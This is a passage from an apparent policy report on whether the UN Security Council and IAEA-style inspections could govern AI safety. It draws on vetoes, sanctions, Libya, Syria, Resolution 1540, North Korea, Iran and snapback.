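Before the Council can impose anything under Chapter VII, it has to determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, describes the decision as political rather than strictly legal, which gives members wide latitude.

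The Council can find a threat to the peace even when there is no army or attacker. In September 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, though it imposed no binding measures. In July 2020 it called the COVID-19 pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase from Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully. Even that took more than three months, because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

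Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures while it considers what else to do. In an AI case, it might ask a host state to suspend a training run. Article 41 covers binding measures short of armed force, such as interrupting economic relations or "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The list is not exhaustive, and Security Council Report notes that some lawyers read its last phrase as covering digital networks. Therefore, the Council could probably order states to stop selling chips to a particular data centre or to cut its connections.

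Article 42 allows the Council to use force by air, sea or land if it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate, even if it has not tried them. The Charter's drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one. Instead, the Council authorises willing governments to use force, and it cannot compel any government to take part.

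These binding decisions need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A draft with fewer than nine votes fails even if no permanent member opposes it. In March 2026 a Russian draft on the war in the Middle East got only four, with the United States and Latvia voting against and nine members abstaining. Dawn, in *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war*, called the American vote a veto, but the draft would have failed without it.

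A permanent member that abstains does not block a decision, although Article 27 requires the permanent members' "concurring votes". The International Court of Justice accepted this long-standing practice in a 1971 opinion on Namibia. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement, though members have mostly ignored that rule. The rule does not cover Chapter VII measures, so a permanent member may veto such measures against itself.

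By September 2025, the Soviet Union and later Russia had cast 104 vetoes on questions of peace and security, the United States 87, Britain 30, China 19 and France 18, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025). These totals understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop or weaken drafts they expect a permanent member to block.

### Putting a company on a sanctions list

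The Charter binds states, so the Council cannot fine a company or summon its directors. But it can seriously harm a company through the states where that company banks and trades. The Council first passes a resolution that defines what conduct qualifies for sanctions and sets up a committee of all fifteen members to keep a list of those sanctioned. Every state must then freeze a listed company's assets on its territory and prevent people there from giving the company money or other resources.

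The Council has used this method on banks, oil companies and shipping firms. In 2011 it froze foreign assets of Libya's central bank and national oil company. In July 2014 its North Korea committee listed Ocean Maritime Management, the operator of a ship on which Panama had found Cuban weapons hidden under sacks of sugar. UN experts later reported that the company had renamed most of its ships and kept trading.

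An AI developer would find it harder to hide from sanctions because it needs banks, chip suppliers, data centres and paying customers, many of which are large companies that check sanctions lists. In November 2024, Slovenia suggested that the Council consider listing "cybercriminals" under its existing sanctions, according to Security Council Report. A sanctions committee could list an AI developer only if a resolution first made the developer's conduct a ground for listing.

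Sanctions face two further obstacles. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can keep a name off the list. Courts may also refuse to apply a listing if the target had no fair hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled EU measures against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's al-Qaida list, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence. A frontier developer could easily afford to bring such a case.

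### The responsibility to protect

At a UN summit in September 2005, world leaders agreed that each state has the primary responsibility to protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people.

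The 2005 text gave the Council no new legal power. In the 1990s, the Council had already treated atrocities and humanitarian disasters as threats to the peace, including in Somalia and Bosnia. The text is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and its phrase "case by case" leaves members free to do nothing. It also did not change the veto. In 2001, an international commission set up by Canada had proposed that permanent members not use their vetoes in such cases unless their vital interests were at stake. It had also suggested turning to the General Assembly or regional organisations if the Council failed to act. Governments adopted neither the limit on vetoes nor these alternatives to the Council.

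The responsibility to protect is a political promise about how governments will use powers they already have. It is legally weaker than Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, a treaty clause in which states consented to intervention. The responsibility to protect covers only four kinds of atrocity, so it would not apply to a government that let a developer release a dangerous model unless someone used the model to commit one of them.

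### Libya

In February 2011 Libyan security forces fired on protesters, and a revolt spread across the country. The Council voted unanimously to impose an arms embargo, freeze assets and refer the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Muammar Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone.

Resolution 1973 followed on 17 March. According to the press release *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (United Nations, 2011), ten members voted for it, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution banned flights over Libya and authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except an occupation force. Air strikes began two days later, and NATO took command by the end of the month. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October, and the Council ended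 the authorisation on 31 October.

Russia and China accused NATO of turning a mandate to protect civilians into a campaign to overthrow Gaddafi's government. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, made the same complaint. NATO aircraft struck command centres and helped rebels advance on cities that Gaddafi still held, and France dropped weapons to rebel fighters despite the arms embargo. The intervening governments replied that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them. The American, British and French leaders wrote in April 2011 that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. They could defend the weapons drops by citing a clause that authorised protective measures despite the embargo.

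The wording supports either reading to some extent, since it gave a purpose but no end date or limit on targets. The critics' case is stronger for the later months, when the rebels were on the offensive. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee also concluded that the operation had drifted into regime change.

Russia and China could not end the authorisation on their own after allowing it to pass, because ending it early would have taken a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. A permanent member asked to abstain on a vaguely worded authorisation against a dangerous AI project would also worry about being unable to end it. An authorisation that expired after a few weeks unless the Council voted to renew it would reduce that worry.

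### Syria

Syria's government also used force against protesters in 2011. The UN's human rights office estimates that the civil war that followed killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years. According to the UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of Security Council vetoes, Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023, and China joined ten of those vetoes.

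| Subject of the drafts | Years | Russian vetoes | Chinese vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning the crackdown, threatening sanctions, or referring Syria to the International Criminal Court | 2011–14 | 4 | 4 |
| Halting the fighting in Aleppo and Idlib | 2016–19 | 3 | 2 |
| Penalties for chemical attacks, or investigations of them | 2017–18 | 6 | 1 |
| Aid deliveries across Syria's borders | 2019–23 | 5 | 3 |

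Russia accepted a 2013 resolution requiring Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and it let aid deliveries continue through fewer crossings. But it vetoed fact-finding as well as punishment. *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* counts four vetoes up to April 2018 that stopped investigations into chemical weapons use. A host state with such an ally could therefore avoid both a penalty and an official finding that it had broken the rules.

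Russia and China often cited Libya as a reason to distrust Western drafts on Syria. That explanation is incomplete, because they had already vetoed drafts together on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Russia also sold arms to Syria and had a naval facility on its coast, whereas Gaddafi had no such ally on the Council. The Council's different responses to Libya and Syria matched these alliances more closely than the number of dead.

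### Rules for every state

The Council has sometimes imposed broad duties on all states instead of singling one out. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are the best-known examples, and every Council member voted for both. Later resolutions added further duties, such as Resolution 2178 of 2014, which requires states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism.

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It requires all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists safe haven. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks, and the resolution immediately made them binding on every state.

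The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, soon after a network led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also make it a crime for such groups to acquire these weapons, and must secure related materials and control their export.

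In both cases the follow-up consisted mainly of paperwork and advice:

- For Resolution 1373, the Council set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee and told states to report to it within 90 days. All of them had sent a first report within about two years. Since 2004 an office of experts has supported the committee and visited countries with their governments' consent.
- For Resolution 1540, a similar committee collects reports and matches states that need help with those that can provide it. More than 180 states have reported at least once, though many still lack some of the required laws. The committee's current mandate runs until November 2032.

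Neither committee can punish a state. Before the vote on Resolution 1540, its American and British sponsors assured other governments that any enforcement would need a separate Council decision. The two resolutions probably produced more legislation than a voluntary appeal would have, but a report that a law exists is little evidence that officials apply it. Resolution 1373 also did not define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to write laws that they could use against their opponents.

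Some governments doubt that the Council may legislate. Pakistan, an elected member in 2004, voted for Resolution 1540 but had first objected to fifteen states making law for the rest. Article 26 of the Charter gives this view some support, because it requires the Council to prepare plans for regulating armaments "to be submitted to the Members", which implies that members should decide on them. But Article 39 does not limit threats to a single event or country, and states have largely accepted both resolutions in practice. Egypt was still raising the objection in a 2024 debate on cyber threats, saying that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body", according to Security Council Report.

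### Whether the Council could legislate on AI safety

The Council appears to have the legal power to act on AI. If an outbreak of disease can threaten the peace, so can an AI system that helps terrorists make a pathogen or that attacks power grids on its own. *Aware but Unwired*, from the Center on International Cooperation, calls the link between AI and Article 39 underdeveloped, but this reflects a lack of practice more than a legal barrier. Once the Council found a threat to the peace, it could follow the structure of Resolution 1540 and require each host state to license frontier developers, test their models before release and protect the models from theft. It could also set up a committee to receive reports.

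Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of AI safety. It requires states to make it a crime to help non-state groups acquire biological weapons, so a developer that knowingly provided such help through a model should be liable under national law, though one that was only careless probably would not be.

The main obstacle is the veto held by the Council's permanent members. Two of them, the United States and China, lead AI development, and each is home to companies whose models a resolution enforcing safety standards would restrict. Either government could veto a penalty on its own developers, so the Council could penalize those developers only if their government allowed it.

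In 2026, the United States opposed general rules as well as penalties. At a Council briefing in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, as Anews reports in *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). China has been more favourable to international cooperation on AI, but at a 2024 Council meeting on ransomware it preferred to send such technical subjects to specialised forums. Russia has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate, according to Security Council Report.

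The Council's past work on technology also gives little sign that a binding resolution is near. Members held 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. All fifteen members agreed in October 2024 that scientific developments deserved more systematic attention. But when Slovenia proposed a statement on AI at the end of 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece joined it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Center on International Cooperation finds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a new subsidiary body on AI.

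On 24 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that governments should work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he looked to a global dialogue and a scientific panel, in which every country has a part, for progress.

A narrow resolution is easier to imagine than a general safety code. The United States and China both have reason to keep terrorists from using powerful models, and neither would gain if a reckless developer moved to a country with no rules. A similar shared interest helped pass Resolution 1540. But the permanent members already had most of the laws that resolution required, so they had to change little. Licensing and testing rules for AI, by contrast, would fall most heavily on the United States and China, whose agreement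 matters most.

Even if the Council adopted a rule, its permanent members could obstruct the monitoring. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under snapback, which restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are in force. In September 2026 they vetoed another year for the panel of experts meant to monitor them, although eleven Council members voted in favour. The National reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) that the two countries had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April, and that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. According to Britain, UN members must still apply the sanctions. However, the Council has lost its own source of evidence on who breaks them.

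### Ways round a veto

A permanent member may decide to abstain, as Russia and China did over Libya. They had no vital interest there, and the Arab League and the Council's three African members supported action. The United States or China might likewise allow measures against a dangerous project in a third country, especially after a serious accident. Either would be much less likely to abstain on sanctions against one of its own leading companies.

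If a veto stops the Council, states can take the matter to the General Assembly. Since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate every veto, and on 1 October 2026 it discussed the one over Iran, as Global Issues reports in *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can also recommend collective measures, including force. No state can veto such a recommendation, but it needs a two-thirds majority and is not binding.

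How much a General Assembly recommendation achieves depends on political pressure. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Security Council drafts on the Suez crisis, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the vote. In March 2022, days after Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

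The General Assembly may be more useful for gathering evidence. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked, the Assembly voted by 105 to 15 to create a body that collects and preserves evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. Syria's government would not cooperate, so investigators worked from abroad with documents, videos and witnesses. They have since helped prosecutors in several countries. The Assembly could set up a similar body for serious AI incidents. That body could analyse attacks using evidence from the victims and take statements from former employees, but it would have no right to enter a data centre or see a developer's internal records.

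Governments can also act in groups outside the UN. After a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024, eleven countries formed their own monitoring team. *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, in Business Standard, mentions a similar team as one possibility for Iran. A coalition can also impose trade restrictions, within the limits of its members' trade agreements, but it gains no right to use force. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018 without Council approval, Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention that few other governments accept.

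Economic coalitions have more difficulty putting pressure on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, than on Iran or North Korea. Many potential members buy American chips and cloud services, or use Chinese models because they are cheap. A penalty that cut off those supplies would immediately hurt the members' own companies.

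## Nuclear inspections in North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. It is the most commonly proposed model for an international AI inspectorate. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine a government or force its way into a building. North Korea refused an inspection in 1993 and went on to build nuclear weapons. Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025.

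### How safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only the Security Council's five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

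Each government declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and a national authority then keeps records of the material. IAEA inspectors audit those records, measure and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. Von Knebel explains in *Case Study* that routine inspections are limited to agreed "strategic points", so inspectors cannot go wherever they like in a plant.

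The accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse. For each period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A result well above zero may mean that someone has removed material, or only that the measurements were poor. The agency judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For example, a hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore depend on seals, cameras and frequent visits as well as the accounts.

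Accounting also cannot detect material that a government never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors found its declared material in order, and von Knebel notes that it was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement with a model text from 1997. It requires a state to report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to research that uses no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reproduces the agency's figures for 2024, when 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them.

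A comprehensive agreement also allows for special inspections, which the agency can request when a state's information or routine access is not enough. According to a minister's summary in Hansard (1992), the record of Britain's parliament, the rules set no fixed notice period and provide for the agency to consult the state first. If the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay. The state can still refuse, and inspectors then have no way to get in.

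### From a suspicion to the Security Council

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the state to explain it. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the agency's director general reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, it then calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members.

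The Statute says that the Board "shall" report, but the standard safeguards agreement says "may". UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by the agency's former safeguards chief Olli Heinonen, concludes that in practice the Board decides for itself whether to report. The Board can also penalize a state by cutting off technical assistance, asking for the return of equipment the agency supplied, and starting the process of suspending the state's membership rights. These penalties would hardly affect a government set on building a bomb. Only the Security Council or states acting by themselves can impose sanctions or use force, so in terms of the deterrence condition, the agency contributes mainly to the chance of detection.

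Heinonen's paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers the eight breaches of comprehensive agreements that directors general had reported to the Board by early 2020.

| State | First report to the Board | How the breach came to light | What the Board did | Security Council response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Information from outside the agency | Reported non-compliance | Resolution 707 |
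| Romania | 1992 | A new government confessed | Reported for information only | None |
| North Korea | 1993 | The agency's own inspections | Reported non-compliance | Resolution 825 |
| Iran | 2003 | Information from outside the agency | Reported non-compliance in 2006 | Resolution 1696 |
| Libya | 2004 | The government confessed | Reported for information only | A statement |
| South Korea | 2004 | The government confessed | Did not report | None |
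| Egypt | 2004 | The agency's own analysis | Did not report | None |
| Syria | 2008 | Information from outside the agency | Reported non-compliance in 2011 | None |

The agency's standard methods uncovered only two of the eight. But none of these states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time of its breach, so the agency might do better today. UNIDIR also notes that no member state openly challenged the inspectors' technical findings in these cases, even when governments disagreed about what to do. Keeping the fact-finding separate from the decision on a penalty is one of the system's strengths.

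A finding may lead to little action, as the Syrian case shows. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the agency later concluded that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, but the Council adopted no resolution on the reactor.

### How North Korea got out

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked for a special inspection of two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Time's *Bomb Brigades* reported that the agency suspected the buildings held nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium the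 country had made.

North Korea refused the inspection in February 1993. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with safeguards, but imposed no penalty. China, North Korea's ally, abstained.

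The agency had sought only one other special inspection by early 2020. Romania's new government requested it in 1992 to clear up plutonium experiments from the communist period, so the power has worked only once, with a willing host. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Heinonen (2010) called for a third, which never took place. He blamed the agency's reluctance partly on a Board decision that special inspections should happen only on "rare occasions", which some officials took to mean practically never. Ten years later, in his UNIDIR paper, he thought that disuse might have raised the threshold for requesting one. The lack of special inspections in South Korea and Libya is poor evidence that the agency was timid, though, because both countries gave inspectors the access they wanted without a formal demand.

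A bargain with the United States achieved more than the referral did. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it was due to take effect. But in the spring of 1994 it unloaded spent fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors make their usual measurements, which destroyed evidence of its past plutonium production. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for new ones of a type less suited to making weapons material. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

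Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The Board held that the safeguards agreement still applied and reported the country to the Council again, but the Council did not adopt a resolution on North Korea until 2006. If an AI treaty had a similar exit clause, a host state could leave as soon as inspectors got close to a forbidden project. The drafters could discourage this by requiring a departing state to give back the chips or other benefits it had received as a member.

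North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Within a week the UN Security Council imposed sanctions and told it to return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea conducted five more tests by September 2017, and the Council gradually banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown at Yongbyon but had to leave in April 2009. The agency has relied on satellite images and other outside information since then.

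Russia and China voted for these sanctions until 2017 but vetoed new ones in May 2022, after a series of North Korean missile launches. On 28 March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had tracked violations since 2009. Thirteen Council members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. Russia wanted the Council to set a time limit on the sanctions. It also had a more immediate reason to close the panel, which was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions remain legally binding, but Russia now has a reason to help North Korea evade them.

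Inspectors noticed the discrepancy within months of the first declaration, so detection was not the main problem. The Council took another thirteen years to impose sanctions over the nuclear programme. By then North Korea had the weapon, and giving it up would have meant losing what its leaders saw as protection against invasion.

### Iran and the deal of 2015

Public reports in 2002 disclosed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities. The Board first heard of the agency's concerns in March 2003 but did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate limits on the programme. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and Russia and China voted in favour.

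The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 and can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran did not comply, and between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council adopted four sets of sanctions. These restricted nuclear, missile and arms trade and froze the assets of listed people and companies. The United States and the European Union added much broader sanctions on oil and banking.

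In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent and to apply the Additional Protocol. The UN sanctions ended in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

The deal also set a deadline for disputes over access. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree about a suspicious site within 14 days, the matter went to a commission of the deal's eight participants. The commission could tell Iran what to do by a vote of five, and the whole procedure could take no more than 24 days. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the votes, so Russia, China and Iran could not block a decision that the other five supported. Iran could still have defied the decision, but it would have risked the return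 of sanctions.

### How snapback turned the veto round

Iran's negotiating partners wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if it cheated. Under the Council's ordinary rules this would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore set out a different procedure, known as snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure by another party to keep its commitments.
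2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If that resolution gets nine votes and no veto, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If the Council adopts no such resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions automatically apply again.

The vote was therefore on whether to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back with a veto. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because it required no resolution. The complaining state also did not need a finding from the IAEA or a court.

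Russia and China had to accept this arrangement in 2015, and they agreed to it for a period due to end on 18 October 2025. The power could only restore penalties that the Council had already adopted, so the same method could not have imposed sanctions on a state that had never been under any.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still verifying Iran's compliance. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback anyway, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. No Council member could veto snapback, but it failed because thirteen of the fifteen members disputed the United States' right to use it and almost every government carried on as if the UN sanctions had not returned.

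No one disputed that Britain, France and Germany were parties to the deal, but they held off using snapback for years while Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Using it would probably have ended what remained of the agreement, including any prospect of restoring its inspections. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the snapback power expired.

On 19 September the draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them enforce them. Both countries refuse to recognise the sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped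 its procedure for settling disputes.

### The strikes and the loss of inspections

The Board of Governors again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned past activities at undeclared sites. The IAEA had concluded that three of the sites belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. It could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards.

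Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites. Neither the Board's finding nor the Security Council authorised the attacks. Inspectors stopped work and left the country by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's text of the agency's November 2026 report. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

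The agency and Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, before snapback took effect. Iran then gave inspectors access to most of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. The Board adopted another critical resolution on 20 November, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, some of which again hit nuclear sites. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) traces what followed. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but soon fell out over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. Under the memorandum, Iran would have at least diluted its enriched uranium and the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according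 to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). On 1 December, talks were still deadlocked and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding. It had put off that step at three earlier meetings, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China opposed the referral, although they had supported the 2006 one, which followed the same procedure. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes their joint statement with Iran, which said the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*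 (2026), because Russia and China would probably block any action in the Council.

Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That amount contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the stock remains at one site but cannot check. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such material within a month. The IAEA (2025) told Iran in July 2025 that a check was overdue, and by November 2026 it had not been able to make one for almost a year and a half.

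*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It does not claim that Iran has done so.

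Iran's ambassador to the agency told the Board in September that the attacks had made safe access impossible, but the four Western powers answer that the director general sees no technical obstacle. Iran also objects on political grounds. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). A government that expects further attacks has a reason not to reveal where its remaining uranium is.

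The bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be working. In October 2026 the agency's director general saw no sign that Iran was trying to rebuild its damaged facilities. But the attacks ended the inspections that had kept track of the existing stock. States considering force against a suspected AI project would face a similar problem, since they could destroy a data centre without knowing whether someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

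### How far AI resembles nuclear material

Nuclear accounting works because uranium and plutonium obey conservation laws. If someone removes 8 kg from a store, it holds 8 kg less. A trained AI model consists of numbers, and a thief who copies them leaves the original intact, so the equation for unaccounted material would still give zero. Inspectors could check who had access to the files, but they could never show that no other copy existed.

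AI chips are closer to fissile material because they are physical and countable, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and frontier developers need them in very large numbers. Many proposals for AI verification therefore concentrate on monitoring chips. But the same chips also run harmless services, and counting them does not show how they are being used. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, whereas the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics. An AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent of the significant quantity, and governments would argue over the revisions.

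Safeguards also serve a different purpose from most AI safety standards. Inspectors check whether nuclear material has gone missing, not whether a reactor is safe to run. As von Knebel observes, the system relies on material accounting rather than on procedures or safety measures. The IAEA does publish nuclear safety standards, but it has no general power to enforce them on member states, even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rule against secret training runs would resemble safeguards, but a rule that developers must test a commercial model and fix dangerous behaviour before release is closer to nuclear safety, where governments have kept the power of enforcement.

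The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only on particular items. The agency has therefore used its strongest inspection rights on countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty copied this division, the United States and China would decide which of their data centres to open to inspectors, while countries with no frontier developers accepted full inspection. The treaty's inspectors might stop dangerous AI projects from spreading to new countries, but they would have little authority over the companies most likely to build dangerous systems first.

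Inspection does not require this division. John Carlson, writing about North Korea for the website 38 North, stresses that the IAEA's mandate can be as wide or as narrow as the parties agree. Governments could give an AI agency the same rights in every country. They could also copy the IAEA's independent technical staff and its use of national authorities to keep records, since neither depends on the properties of uranium.

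The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their own weapons under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let each send inspectors to the other's missile bases. Under New START, the United States and Russia made similar visits from 2011 until 2020. Both treaties relied on reciprocity rather than on an international agency or the Security Council. Each side accepted foreign inspectors because it wanted to send its own, and each could rebuild its arsenal if the other cheated. The United States and China could make a similar exchange over AI if both wanted to limit their own developers and could find something to inspect that was as hard to hide as a missile.

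## Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

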